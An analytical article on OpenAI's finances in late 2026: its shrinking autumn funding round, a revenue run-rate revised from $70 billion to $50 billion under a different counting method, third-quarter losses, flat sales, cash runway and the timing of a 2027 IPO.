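After Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had secured about $11 billion. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but sales then stopped growing. OpenAI probably had enough money to get through 2027, and it was aiming to list in the first half of that year.

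### The autumn funding round

Investors started the talks about a private round. On September 15, three days after Fortune published Altman's interview, the *Financial Times* reported that large investors had discussed a round with OpenAI at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of growing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its latest models. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the *Financial Times* report and that the *New York Times*'s sources stressed that the company had not decided anything.

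The first price was 41 percent above the March valuation of $852 billion, and the second was 76 percent above it. Dina described $1.5 trillion as roughly double OpenAI's last valuation, but that comparison uses the pre-money figure of $730 billion.

OpenAI did not urgently need the cash from the funding round. One person told Bloomberg that the money could let the company delay its listing by one or two quarters and pay for acquisitions. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, also mentions a possible delay, along with OpenAI's infrastructure spending. SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were among the existing investors in talks. OpenAI wanted to finish the round before Anthropic went public, but it was still looking for investors when Anthropic listed on November 19.

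| Date of report | Amount | Valuation | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | Not given | About $1.2 trillion, in early talks | *Financial Times* |
| September 16 | Not given | At least $1.5 trillion, OpenAI's own view | *New York Times* |
| November 2 | Less than half of a $30 billion target raised | $1.25 trillion, down from a target of $1.4 trillion | *Wall Street Journal* |
| November 11 | First $11 billion completed | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg |
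| December 1 | Target of $20 billion, not yet reached | $1.25 trillion | *Financial Times* |

*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes the Journal's story, and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries Bloomberg's. The $11 billion was 37 percent of the original target and 55 percent of the smaller one.

OpenAI's final price was only 4 percent above the $1.2 trillion that investors had discussed in September. But those investors had not committed any money, and it is unclear how much they would have put in.

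#### Why investors held back

According to Landymore, investors told the *Financial Times* that they were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was using up cash. An adviser to wealthy individuals said none of their clients wanted to take part. Another investor blamed the market more than the company, saying the "air has come out of the bubble".

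Potential buyers of OpenAI's shares have a reason to complain about the price, so these comments alone are weak evidence that demand was poor. OpenAI's decision to lower both targets is much better evidence.

OpenAI answered its critics by pointing to its growth, which does not answer their complaints about secrecy and cash. Forlini reported that the company told Fortune it was "rapidly growing" and "increasingly diversified", that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and that advertising was growing quickly. OpenAI also has high hopes for Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products.

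#### Why OpenAI did not cut the price further

A lower valuation would have diluted OpenAI's existing owners only slightly more. The company is selling about 1.6 percent of itself to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, compared with the roughly 2.3 percent it would have sold at the March valuation.

OpenAI probably cared more about how the price would affect its staff and its IPO. Employees hold a lot of shares, and a round at the March valuation would have shown them that their shares had gained nothing in more than six months. It would also have given IPO investors a reason to value the company at less than $1 trillion.

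But the higher price creates a problem for the IPO. In June, Altman reportedly refused to list at less than $1 trillion. If OpenAI now listed at that valuation, the investors who bought in the autumn would lose 20 percent.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. OpenAI had earlier indicated $70 billion for September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Some outlets gave the earlier figure as $68 billion.

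The difference came from sales through partners such as cloud companies. OpenAI normally counts only its share of certain partner sales, while Anthropic counts them in full. Investors wanted to compare the two companies directly, so OpenAI gave them a figure calculated by Anthropic's method, according to sources cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

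Suppose an AI company sells $30 million of services directly in a month. Customers also pay a cloud company $20 million to use the AI company's models. The cloud company keeps $15 million and passes the other $5 million on to the AI company.

| | Counting partner sales in full | Counting only the company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $30 million | $30 million |
| Partner sales | $20 million | $5 million |
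| Monthly revenue | $50 million | $35 million |
| Annualized revenue | $600 million | $420 million |
| Left after the partner's cut | $35 million | $35 million |

The company has the same $35 million to spend under both methods, and both can comply with US accounting rules.

OpenAI's other figures support this explanation. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had grown 77 percent during the third quarter. If it reached $50 billion at the end of September, it must have been about $28 billion at the start of July. The midpoint is $39 billion a year, or $9.8 billion for one quarter, which almost exactly matches the revenue OpenAI later reported.

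The lower figure also fits what Friar told staff in August, that annualized revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of July. That would have put it at about $38 billion, close to the $40 billion that the press reported that month. So the larger figure had made OpenAI's growth look much faster than it was, and the company had not lost $20 billion of business between September and October.

#### How much the correction mattered

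The stock market reacted badly. Oracle's shares fell 5.5 percent on October 8 and CoreWeave's fell 8 percent, Wheatley reported. Both companies have large contracts with OpenAI, so their shareholders need it to keep growing. The Nasdaq lost 1.25 percent, although it had opened lower before the *Financial Times* published its story.

Investors who already knew both figures had no reason to value OpenAI differently after the correction, but any who had compared the $70 billion with OpenAI's earlier figures would have badly overestimated its growth. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on how clearly it labeled the larger figure, and the investor documents are not public.

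The correction also made the funding round look more expensive. A valuation of $1.4 trillion was 20 times the larger revenue figure but 28 times the smaller one. OpenAI cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, which was still 25 times the smaller figure. Investors had paid about 35 times revenue in March, but OpenAI was smaller then and had more room to grow.

Even the $50 billion is partly a forecast. OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The projection is based on recent usage, so it will be too high if customers have just had an unusually busy month.

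### Third-quarter results

OpenAI shared its third-quarter results with investors on a call on November 10. Revenue was $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The Information first reported the figure in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, citing a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's sources confirmed it, and OpenAI declined to comment.

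Bloomberg attributed the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Brockman said that OpenAI's business from companies had doubled during the quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue. OpenAI had not expected to reach half until the end of the year.

OpenAI grew about as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion. Anthropic counts partner sales in full and OpenAI does not, which exaggerates the gap between their revenues. Counting those sales in full raised OpenAI's annualized revenue by 40 percent. If it would raise quarterly revenue by the same percentage, OpenAI took in about $14 billion by Anthropic's method.

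#### Two figures for the same loss

Press reports put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller figure is the adjusted loss, which excludes share awards to staff. Those awards cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to a Journal report cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding them to the adjusted loss gives $13.5 billion, the figure in the *Financial Times*.

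The adjusted figure comes from investor documents that the Journal saw, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In those documents, OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was minus 109 percent, meaning it had an adjusted operating loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue.

The $13.5 billion figure is a better guide to what an S-1 would show, because accounting rules count share awards as an expense. The awards also reduce other shareholders' stakes in the company. Neither figure measures OpenAI's cash burn.

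#### Whether growth was reducing the losses

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 |
| Costs without share awards | 16.8 | 20.9 | +4.1 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 | +0.8 |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 | −$0.41 |

OpenAI's losses grew in dollars but shrank as a share of its revenue. For every extra dollar of revenue, it spent another $1.24. Some of that money went to developing future models, so this does not mean that OpenAI lost money on each new customer.

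OpenAI spent $2.35, including share awards, for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.60 in 2025. Its operating loss for the quarter was $13.5 billion, almost two-thirds of its loss for the whole of 2025.

### Flat sales in October and November

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, the Journal reported in early December, citing unnamed people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI was performing nearly 20 percent below its internal projections for the quarter. If that shortfall applies to annualized revenue, OpenAI had expected to reach about $62 billion by then.

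The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, and said existing customers were not spending more. Forlini mentions strong competition from Google's new Neon model and from Anthropic. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. GPT-6.2 cannot explain all of the problem, because OpenAI's sales were already flat in October.

OpenAI told the Journal that it was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. It also repeated that advertising was growing fast and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. The doubling of business revenue that it cited to Fortune was in the third quarter, so it is not evidence against a report about October and November.

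OpenAI's fourth-quarter results could still look good. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, the company will take in $12.5 billion in the quarter, 25 percent more than in the third, because sales were much lower in July and August than in September. Revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, well above the $30 billion target that the press reported in April. The forecast OpenAI was missing was therefore a more ambitious one made later, probably after its strong summer.

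Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell on December 4 after the news. CoreWeave's fell 12 percent and Nvidia's 8 percent, though Nvidia was also in turmoil after Jensen Huang's Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares barely moved.

### How long the money would last

The Information reported in early December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. OpenAI had forecast $25 billion in the spring and about $27 billion by the summer. Its revenue for the year was likely to be higher than planned, so rising costs must explain the increase. The most likely reason is more spending on computing power, but the published accounts do not break down the figure.

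A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $45 billion a year, that would last almost three years.

| Money at the start of December 2026 | Cash burn per year | The money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $45 billion, the forecast for 2026 | October 2029 |
| $117 billion, a lower estimate of its cash | $45 billion | July 2029 |
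| $130 billion | $56 billion, the average of a forecast for 2026 to 2030 | April 2029 |
| $130 billion | $105 billion, if the 2027 forecast rises as much as the 2026 one did | February 2028 |

The first row is only a rough guide, partly because the source may not have meant cash. A balance sheet also lists a company's other assets, such as equipment and investments in other companies. OpenAI started 2026 with roughly $25 billion in cash. Adding the $122 billion from the March round and the $11 billion from the autumn, then subtracting eleven months of spending at the forecast rate, gives about $117 billion. OpenAI may have borrowed the other $13 billion, or may hold it in a form it cannot easily spend.

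The burn rate is also likely to rise. OpenAI expected to use about $278 billion in cash from 2026 through 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). That averages $56 billion a year. OpenAI had earlier forecast a burn of $63 billion for 2027, but its forecast for 2026 has since risen by two-thirds. A similar increase would raise the 2027 forecast to $105 billion. OpenAI could probably avoid this pessimistic case by slowing its purchases of computing power.

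OpenAI would have to raise money long before it ran out, because suppliers and lenders would start to worry while it still had tens of billions of dollars left. But it can still borrow, sell more shares privately or go public.

These figures also suggest that the autumn round matters little to OpenAI's survival. The full $20 billion would pay for about five months at the 2026 rate, or less than four months at the $63 billion a year once forecast for 2027. That roughly fits the delay of one or two quarters that Bloomberg's source described. The $9 billion still missing in early December would cover about ten weeks. If OpenAI fails to raise it, the damage to its reputation with investors would probably be worse than the missing cash.

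### The timetable for a listing

On November 4, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Journal technology conference in Napa, California, that he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027. When the interviewer asked whether it could go public that year, he said yes, according to Kitson. His public statement is better evidence than the reports from unnamed people, but he did not promise that OpenAI would list.

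EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, but does not name a source. Three days later, Forlini wrote only that OpenAI planned to go public "sometime in 2027". OpenAI has not announced a date.

OpenAI would have to publish its S-1 by about June 8 to start trading by June 30, according to Gibson Dunn's timetable. It would also need newer accounts than the ones it was preparing for a 2026 listing. From mid-February, a company going public must include audited results for the previous year, so OpenAI's S-1 would cover 2024 through 2026. From mid-May, it would also have to include results for the first quarter of 2027.

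Investors would therefore see whether sales recovered after November. If OpenAI listed in March or April, they would see only fourth-quarter results, when growth had stalled. If it waited until June, it could also show them first-quarter results, which might be better, but it would have little time left to meet its target. A delay of one or two quarters would move the IPO to the second half of 2027, still within the year Brockman gave.
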